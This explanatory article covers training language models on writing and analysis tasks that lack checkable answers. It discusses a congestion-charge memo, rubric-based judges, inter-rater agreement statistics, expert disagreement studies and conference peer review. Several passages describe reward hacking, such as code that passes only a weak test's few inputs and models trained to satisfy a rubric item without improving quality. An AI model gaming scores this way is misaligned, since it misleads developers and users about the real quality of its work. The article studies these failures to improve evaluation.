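# Training AI for writing and analysis tasks that have no checkable answer

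## What does it mean for a writing task to have no checkable answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write research reports, policy analyses, summaries and essays. Developers improve a model at a task largely by scoring its attempts and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. A computer can often score attempts at mathematics and programming by checking them against a correct answer or a test. Analytical writing usually has neither, so developers rely on substitutes such as expert ratings, checklists that another model applies, and automatic fact checks. Researchers are still working out how closely these substitutes reflect the quality of the writing.

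### A memo on a congestion charge

Suppose a mayor's office asks for a ten-page memo on whether the city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The writer has to describe the effects of such charges elsewhere, forecast traffic and revenue, weigh the cost to drivers against the benefit to bus passengers, and recommend a decision. How could anyone mark the finished memo right or wrong?

Some parts of a writing task with no checkable answer can still be checked. A checker can compare each figure with its source and open each cited document to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Forecasts can be checked once they come due. For example, New York began charging cars $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street on January 5, 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge, had projected $500 million a year in net revenue. The MTA's first-anniversary press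 release, *ICYMI* (2026), put the first year's total at over $550 million.

Another failed forecast came from the MTA's environmental assessment, which predicted more trucks on the Cross-Bronx Expressway, according to *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026), from the advocacy outlet Streetsblog NYC. The MTA has since reported that truck traffic there fell 4.3%. The agency has an interest in good news, and the timing of the drop doesn't establish that the congestion charge caused it. Still, a 2024 memo that quoted the assessment accurately would have passed a citation check and misinformed the mayor.

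The overall verdict on the congestion charge is harder to mark, even with a year of data. In the MTA's release, Governor Kathy Hochul said the programme had met or exceeded expectations "by every measure". *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, an analysis in the New York policy journal Vital City, calls it "a qualified success". Its author supports the charge and had used their own traffic model to forecast at least $60 million a month in net revenue and traffic 4 to 5% faster inside the zone.

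These verdicts differ in large part because they use different benchmarks. Revenue of $550 million a year is about $46 million a month, which beats the MTA's projection but falls short of the analyst's. The MTA reports that weekday traffic in the zone is 4% faster than in 2024, while the analyst, using taxi and Uber location records, finds speeds barely higher than the year before. The same records show speeds falling by about 5% a year from 2022 to 2024. Flat speeds in 2025 could therefore count as a gain, but only compared with what speeds would have been that year without the charge, which nobody can observe.

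### Three reasons an answer can be missing

Sometimes the answer exists but nobody has published it. The Vital City analyst assumed that 1% of car entries were same-day repeats, which are exempt from a second toll, and calculated that a true share of 10% would cut revenue by $3 million a month. The MTA had not published the true share, but anyone who obtained it could easily check that line of the memo.

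Sometimes competent experts would accept different answers. Two economists with the same figures could give the mayor opposite advice because one gives more weight to a commuter's $9 and the other to a bus passenger's saved minutes. Further measurement would not resolve their disagreement. Memos with conflicting recommendations could all be good, so it would be unfair to grade them against an answer key that listed only one recommendation.

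The most troublesome case is when experts agree but their shared judgement is unreliable. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and a panel of them would have given high marks to a paper built on it. In the memo, such an error is most likely in a claim about the distant future, such as where firms and families will settle over twenty years. Transport economists may share the same models and blind spots, and the outcome arrives too late to correct them. Asking more experts will reveal a disagreement over values, but it will not reveal a mistake that they all make.

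Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give names to these differences. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and their own concern is research on AI safety that AI systems carry out. They place tasks on a spectrum:

- **Crisp tasks** have clear criteria. Success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment.
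- **Fuzzy tasks** lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Examples are identifying the objects in a picture and deciding what a research paper implies.
- **Hard-to-supervise tasks** are fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. For example, most people can easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even though they can't write down a rule for doing so. The memo includes work on tasks that range from easy to hard to supervise.

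| Part of the memo | What could mark it | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue to date | The agency's accounts | Crisp |
| A quotation from an official assessment | The assessment | Crisp |
| Next year's traffic | A traffic count, one year later | Crisp, after a delay |
| Clear and readable prose | Readers' opinions | Fuzzy, fairly easy to supervise |
| The recommendation | Expert opinion, which may divide | Fuzzy |
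| Effect on the city's economy over 20 years | Expert opinion, which may share an error | Hard to supervise |

Bowkis and colleagues class writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, because they think people can give a reliable training signal for it. That is plausible for the prose but much less so for the analysis inside a policy memo, where the reader has to judge a causal inference or a long-range forecast. The reader may see at once that a paragraph is well written and still have no idea whether it is true. The same paper counts many research tasks as hard to supervise.

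### How a score trains a model

The main method for training a model on scores is reinforcement learning. The model writes several drafts in response to one request, and each draft receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely and drafts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many requests. It doesn't require an ideal answer, as long as a person or an automated system scores the drafts.

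*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known example of training on tasks with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 drafts for each question, and training favoured the drafts that scored above the group's average. A program scored them. For mathematics, it compared the model's final answer, given in a fixed format, with the correct one. For programming, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

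Quick marking matters because training produces so many drafts. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 drafts in each, or about 5.3 million in total. If these had been policy memos and an expert had spent half an hour marking each one, the work would have taken roughly 2.7 million hours.

Programs can now check very large pieces of work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that independently written checking programs accepted the proof. A day after the release, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified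 the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). People still had to judge whether the formal statement in the library expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short and experts had vetted it. For the congestion memo, there is no comparable statement of what a correct memo would be.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where a program can mark answers: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. Even in these areas, a model can exploit a weak test. If the tests for code cover just a few inputs, code that works only on those inputs will earn full marks.

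The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The congestion memo lacks most of these, since a traffic forecast takes a year to check and people may never agree on the right recommendation. Wei also points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, whereas in mathematics checking a solution is usually faster than producing one. He adds that preparation, such as compiling an answer key, can make a task easier to check. This would help with the memo's unpublished figures but do little for its recommendation.

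One possible way around this problem is to train a model only on checkable tasks and hope that its writing improves too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a version of this idea on small open models. They trained copies of one model on 5,000 requests each, varying the kind of request and how the answers were scored. One copy trained on mathematics problems marked by a program, and another on open-ended chat requests scored by a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to predict which answers people like. The two copies scored almost the same on a standard mathematics test, at 79.8% and 79.2%.

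AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers in open-ended conversation beat a reference model's. The untrained model scored 4.3%, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9%, and the copy trained on chat 61.2%. A different model, trained by others on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3%. So practice on checkable tasks did improve performance on open-ended ones, but the gain levelled off early. However, another language model judged the answers, and part of the gap could reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. Chat requests are also much simpler than policy memos.

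### Judges, rubrics and proxies

When no program can mark the work, developers commonly use a judge, a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The term "rubric" comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these yes-or-no criteria "atomic" and contrasts them with holistic marking, in which the judge gives a single overall verdict. A rubric for the memo might award three points for a revenue forecast with a stated range and two for a discussion of low-income drivers.

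Scores of this sort are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the quality people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while that quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The item on low-income drivers shows how this happens. Among memos by human analysts who have never seen the rubric, those that discuss low-income drivers are probably more thorough, so the item is evidence of the whole memo's quality. After training on the rubric, every memo has a paragraph on low-income drivers, even the careless ones. The judge still awards the two points correctly, but they no longer distinguish good memos from bad ones.

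DeepSeek-AI named writing as a task for which a reliable reward model is hard to build. The company did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It had no program to grade responses to general requests, so it used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training on open-ended writing without a reliable check usually produces fluent but low-quality text.

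This is compatible with the view of Bowkis and colleagues that people can supervise writing reliably. An editor may judge a paragraph well, while a model trained to imitate the editor's ratings misjudges texts unlike any the editor rated. Training over millions of drafts creates many opportunities to reward those texts.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Without an answer key, researchers often check whether experts agree with one another and whether a judge agrees with the experts. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can make the raters seem much more reliable than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other.

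If two raters each approve 180 of the same 200 memos (90%) and give the same verdict on 170, they agree 85% of the time. If each had instead approved 90% of the memos at random, both would approve a given memo with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would still agree 82% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

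kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two raters, this gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is low because the raters mostly disagreed about which memos to reject. Both approved 165 memos and both rejected 5, while each rejected another 15 that the other approved. Each rater therefore rejected only a quarter of the 20 memos that the other rejected. That matters more than the 85% agreement to a mayor's office that wants to catch bad memos.

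Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If each rater had approved half of the memos and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. A low kappa can mean that nearly every memo in the batch was acceptable or that the raters see quality differently, and a reader needs the approval rates to tell which. A high kappa doesn't establish that the raters are right, because they can share a mistaken belief, as two physicists scoring papers about the aether in 1880 could have done.

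## How far do experts agree on which work is better?

Experts who score whole pieces of analytical work often agree little more than they would by chance. They agree much more on narrow questions, such as whether a report mentions a particular fact. A model trained to match expert ratings of whole pieces therefore also learns the raters' mistakes and preferences, and a test that uses those ratings as its answer key will mark some good answers wrong.

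### A test of research judgement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement on a task that resembles judging policy memos. Working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they asked ten AI safety researchers to judge proposals for experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was what research would help when a company's defences against malicious instructions do well on tests but fail against new attacks.

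Four researchers read each set of three proposals. Working alone, each scored the proposals from 1, the level of a typical chatbot's idea, to 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone on a batch of five questions and another hour discussing it, or ten minutes per proposal in total.

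Two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
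| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among the judgements that researchers felt sure of afterwards, from 59% to 68%. Discussion may help people learn which of their opinions deserve confidence, but the evidence is thin. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, even if the comparisons were independent. The rise could therefore be chance. All seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed with the others more often than in their first judgements, but four of them contributed four comparisons or fewer.

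### What filtering keeps and discards

To turn these ratings into a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences. They paired two proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Paired proposals could be written for different questions, since the researchers had scored them all on the same scale. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference 77% of the time.

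Filtering makes the test more useful for comparing models, because if the answer key were close to random, a model with excellent judgement would score about the same as one with none.

But the test leaves out nearly all the close calls. Of the 285 comparisons after discussion between proposals that answered the same question, and in which neither side had a tie, only 58 carried strong confidence, and only 18 of those also had a two-point gap. A funder or a mayor's office often has to choose between two decent options, and the 77% doesn't measure how well experts do that.

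The filter also means that the test mostly represents the judgement of three researchers. Together they supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, with one of them supplying 38, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. The agreement figure is also sensitive to the filtering. It ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were removed to enforce the ten-appearance limit, and it fell to about 70% without the four most common proposals.

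Of the 19 AI models tested, the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Part of the problem was that models favoured proposals that answered the question closely, although they were told to judge the idea itself. With the question hidden, five leading models scored an average of 17 points higher on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

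Low agreement can also make a comparison between people and AI look more informative than it is. In a separate exercise with no discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred model-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random choices would have produced both results, so the even split does not show that the two kinds of proposal were equally good.

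### How disagreement limits a score

Agreement between experts can be converted into an estimate of how often each expert is right, given some strong assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is truly better, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

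agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 77% implies that each rater is right about 87% of the time. The initial 53% implies about 62%.

If 87% of the labels in an answer key are right, a perfect judge will match the key only 87% of the time, so 87% is the test's ceiling. Baig and colleagues give expert performance as 77%, which is lower because two imperfect raters disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake. A model could therefore score above 77% on this test. If a model is right with probability q, and a label is right with probability p, the model will match the key with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With p at 0.87, Fable 5's score of 60% implies that it is right about 64% of the time.

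These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. The assumption of equal skill fails first, because the labels came from researchers who felt sure, while the researchers who checked them could have any level of confidence. Perfect labels and checkers who are right 77% of the time would also produce 77% agreement. Checkers who are right only 62% of the time could not, because they would agree with even perfect labels only 62% of the time. So, if the rest of the model holds, the filter must have selected pairs that were easier for everyone, and it may also have selected more reliable labels.

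The researchers' mistakes may not be independent either. Suppose a shared false belief leads all of them to choose the worse proposal in 20% of pairs. They would agree on all of those pairs, so overall agreement could still be 77%, but each researcher would be right only about 66% of the time instead of 87%.

There may also be no single true ranking. For example, half of all researchers might care most about a project's importance and half about whether a small team could finish it. If the two standards favour different proposals in 46% of pairs, two researchers picked at random will agree only 77% of the time, even if everyone applies their own standard perfectly.

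The labels in Baig and colleagues' test record which proposals researchers preferred from reading them. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents choose experiments, points out that judgements of research ideas can change once someone carries them out. The best check would be to carry out the proposals and see which experiments taught researchers more.

### Agreement in finance, intelligence, medicine and other work

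Agreement is often low outside AI safety too, including among conference and journal reviewers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five annotators scored chatbots' answers to questions about the annual reports of seven large American technology companies. The questions called for analysis, such as assessing a company's competitive position. Mohsin measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but can handle several raters and missing scores.

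Across five chatbots and five qualities, alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, and even on factual accuracy it never passed 0.10. The chatbots' average scores were also close, from 3.92 to 4.08 out of 5. Averages over many answers can reveal a real difference between chatbots even when single scores are unreliable, because some of the random variation cancels out. Mohsin treats the differences as tendencies rather than a definitive ranking. But with alpha this low, one annotator's score is very weak evidence of whether a particular answer is good.

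Counting how often most raters agree can overstate their agreement even more than percent agreement does. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) asked three analysts to rate question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from intelligence reports. All three scored a shared set of 100 pairs from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including clarity and faithfulness to the source. At least two of the three gave the same score 99% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.24.

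The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because, on a three-point scale, at least two of the three analysts match unless all three give different scores. If each had scored at random, giving 3 to 70% of pairs, 2 to 25% and 1 to 5%, at least two would have matched about 95% of the time. All three analysts gave the same score 63% of the time. Solopova and colleagues explain the low kappa by the large share of top scores and by one analyst who was stricter than the others. The analysts mostly disagreed about whether a pair was good or merely acceptable, a distinction that matters when most of the work is decent.

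Physicians agree somewhat more when they judge one criterion at a time. In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, they decide whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. It cites the original evaluation's figure of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, while physicians split on 22.5% of the cases it analysed. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of cases. Compared with that chance rate, the observed 22.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, if every case had two graders, as most did.

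Differences in strictness between physicians account for little of the disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Replacing a few graders would therefore do little to improve the ratings.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also measured agreement among experienced professionals, in 44 occupations. They compared finished work, such as legal documents and sales forecasts, without being told which came from a person and which from an AI model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so the formula for p doesn't apply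 directly.

Experts agreed most about work from the weaker models, which they could more easily tell apart from human work. As models improve, comparisons with human work are therefore likely to become noisier, and a developer will need more comparisons to detect the same improvement.

Two further studies show how much agreement depends on the task. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 tools for AI agents that do medical research, and agreed on the grade for only 28. Their kappa, which gave partial credit for near misses, was 0.27. The raters in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) scored conversations for skill in project management and conflict resolution. After several rounds of practice applying the same standards, they reached a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64.

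### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) broke the judgement of long research reports into thousands of small criteria. One criterion for a report on the history of a type of computer game was that it should say the 1980 game *Rogue* inspired the later game *Hack*. Pairs of annotators marked 3,695 such criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Their kappa was 0.84 before a third person settled any disagreements.

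In the same study, three experts rated each of 72 whole reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues averaged the ratings but give no figure for how much the three experts agreed, so the 0.84 shouldn't be taken as evidence that experts agree on which report is better.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the criteria are objective. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses the same kind of agreement measure as Patwardhan and colleagues. Its experts agreed 99.8% of the time on whether the work met each criterion, such as having the right calculated values, required fields or formatting. The difference from 71% comes mostly from what the experts had to judge. Checking a total against a stated tolerance requires far less judgement than choosing the better of two legal documents.

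Written standards can also raise agreement on questions that call for judgement. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI-written news answers and turned their reasoning into detailed instructions. Other experts who applied the instructions reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality, and 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality. Forum AI, the company behind the study, builds automated judges from expert standards, so it has an interest in the method's success.

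When experts kept disagreeing about a standard, Goldfarb and colleagues revised its wording or scale. This makes the ratings more consistent but not necessarily better. For example, if a city told its reviewers to count any memo that gives a revenue range as rigorous, they would agree almost perfectly and still approve bad forecasts.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Whether it helps to ask more experts and average their scores depends on why the experts disagreed. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate.

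| Cause of disagreement | Share | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would find or how future AI would behave | 23% | Unsettled facts, or expertise |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% | Values |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Expertise |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Unclear writing |
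| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Unclear task |
| Other | 19% | Mixed |

Averaging raters' judgments works best when their errors are random, though it can take many raters. If each rater is right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 68% of the time. Reaching 87% would take about 20 raters. At ten minutes per rater, each proposal would then take more than three hours of expert time.

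Discussion can correct a misreading more easily, because one person can point to the sentence that the other missed. When Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' initial scores with their partners', agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% after discussion. The 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, so it is weak evidence against averaging, but it fits the idea that discussion adds information.

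Averaging scores can do harm when reviewers differ in expertise. Suppose five economists review the congestion memo and only one knows that its main study has a serious data error. She scores the memo 1 out of 5, and the others give it 4. The average of 3.4 hides the opinion the mayor most needs to hear. Letting her explain the problem would help, as would giving more weight to reviewers who know the subject. Baig and colleagues recommend assigning proposals to researchers by their narrower specialities.

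But experience doesn't always produce reliable expertise. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field has learnable patterns and people get feedback on their judgements. A doctor may soon learn whether a treatment worked, but economists get almost no such feedback on the memo's 20-year forecasts, so averaging their views would preserve any mistake they share.

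Averaging experts' scores does not resolve differences in their values. If the economist who favours bus passengers gives the memo 5 and the one who favours drivers gives it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a memo both consider mediocre. Goldfarb and colleagues call lasting disagreement of this kind "reasonable pluralism". They refer it to a larger group of experts and, if that group cannot agree either, take a majority vote. The vote produces a usable label, but that label reflects the priorities of whichever side has more experts on the panel.

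Raters sometimes disagree because they need more information. In the HealthBench data, missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it suggests a simple improvement. Telling physicians a patient's age or current medicines may resolve a disagreement that a third physician's vote would only override.

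When a model learns from many scored drafts, random errors in the scores partly cancel and mainly slow learning, but a preference that most raters share consistently steers the model towards it. If most of the economists on a panel favour drivers, a model trained on their average scores will learn to write memos that favour drivers, and more ratings from the same panel will teach it that preference more precisely.

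## What does peer review show about judging work with no answer key?

In peer review, researchers read a paper by others in their field, list its weaknesses and recommend whether to publish it. This is a long-established way of judging work that has no answer key, and conferences have tested it by experiment. Two committees that judge the same papers agree more often than they would by chance, but they accept very different sets of papers. AI reviewers now write criticisms that experts often rate as highly as those of good human reviewers, but the scores they give are much less dependable. These scores differ widely between models, and authors can sometimes raise them by rewriting a paper without doing any new research.

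### Reviewing the same papers twice

NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences and accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment and compares it with the first. The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

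| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees choosing papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees agreed more often than that, with a kappa of about 0.34, which is close to the figure for the physicians who graded chatbot replies in HealthBench.

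Even 0.34 slightly overstates the agreement, because the comparison includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and each withdrawal counts as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of the rest, and kappa is about 0.31.

Many of the disagreements between the two committees were close calls. The senior reviewers marked which of their recommendations could have gone the other way, and counting those cases as agreement cuts the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

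The two sets of committees agreed least about which papers were best. One set picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This choice is more subjective than a score, because organisers also consider how many people a talk would interest. Disagreement about the best papers still matters for training, which pushes a model towards the top of the scale.

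Discussion barely increased agreement. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after authors had answered the first reviews and reviewers had discussed each paper. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Baig and colleagues also found that discussion did not raise agreement overall among AI safety researchers. Unfamiliarity with the work can't explain all of the disagreement, because co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

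### Did the scores predict anything?

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed data from the 2014 conference, which they had chaired. They split each score into a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, a part for how strict the reviewer generally was, and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share.

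The share due to individual opinion may be higher. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel much of their individual opinion, so under this model the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. That implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between two single reviewers, which would make individual opinion about 70% of the variation.

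Later data from another field fit the lower figure. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) studied 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language technology conferences. Different reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.26.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often other researchers later cited a paper. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Citations correlated slightly more with reviewers' answers to a separate question about likely impact (0.16), and most with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25). Perhaps reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations.

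For the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.22. They conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The first claim seems overstated, because 0.22 is a weak correlation and one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The second claim is also uncertain, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. Citations are only a proxy for quality, since a fashionable paper can collect thousands and still be wrong.

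More agreement would not necessarily have made the decisions better. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones. If every reviewer shares a misconception, they will reject the same kind of paper each time, but if only a few hold it, such a paper will sometimes be accepted.

### How good are AI reviewers' criticisms?

Reviewers' written criticisms can be valuable even when their scores are not. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from the journal *Nature Communications*. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files, run code and search the web.

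For each criticism, a scientist in the paper's subfield decided whether it was correct and, if so, rated its significance from 0 to 2. If the rating was above 0, the scientist then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for the criticism. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | All three |
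|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. This limit probably explains part of the difference in significance, because a reviewer who can list only five problems will leave out minor ones such as typos.

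The limit also hides an advantage of the human reviewers. Over the whole study, the top-rated humans received 544 ratings that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so an author got about twice as many fully useful points from the best human. This may be why the scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to AI than the table. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

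Two of the scientists rated the same 908 criticisms. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28, and on significance 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that falls less when one verdict dominates. It was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The AI reviewers' lead is largest on significance, where the experts agreed least often.

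King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews against a demanding human standard. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews before a paper goes to a journal. These papers had 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with custom instructions and web search.

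OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the reviews without labels. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review with web search won in 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner.

Model judges often favour text by other models, so this result needs independent support. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30. But the editors had not read the papers, so although they could see which review seemed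 more thorough and helpful, they had no direct way to tell which was right about the paper.

A separate accuracy check found that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews were incorrect (5.5%), against 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found AI reviewers less accurate than the best humans. But King and Worthington used a newer model, which may be more accurate, and compared it with every human reviewer instead of the best of several.

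The two studies also counted errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the paper under review contained evidence against it. Kim and colleagues traced many AI errors to a poor grasp of a subfield's methods. For example, an AI reviewer might demand a control experiment that specialists know is unnecessary. The paper would probably not explain why, so King and Worthington's check could miss the mistake.

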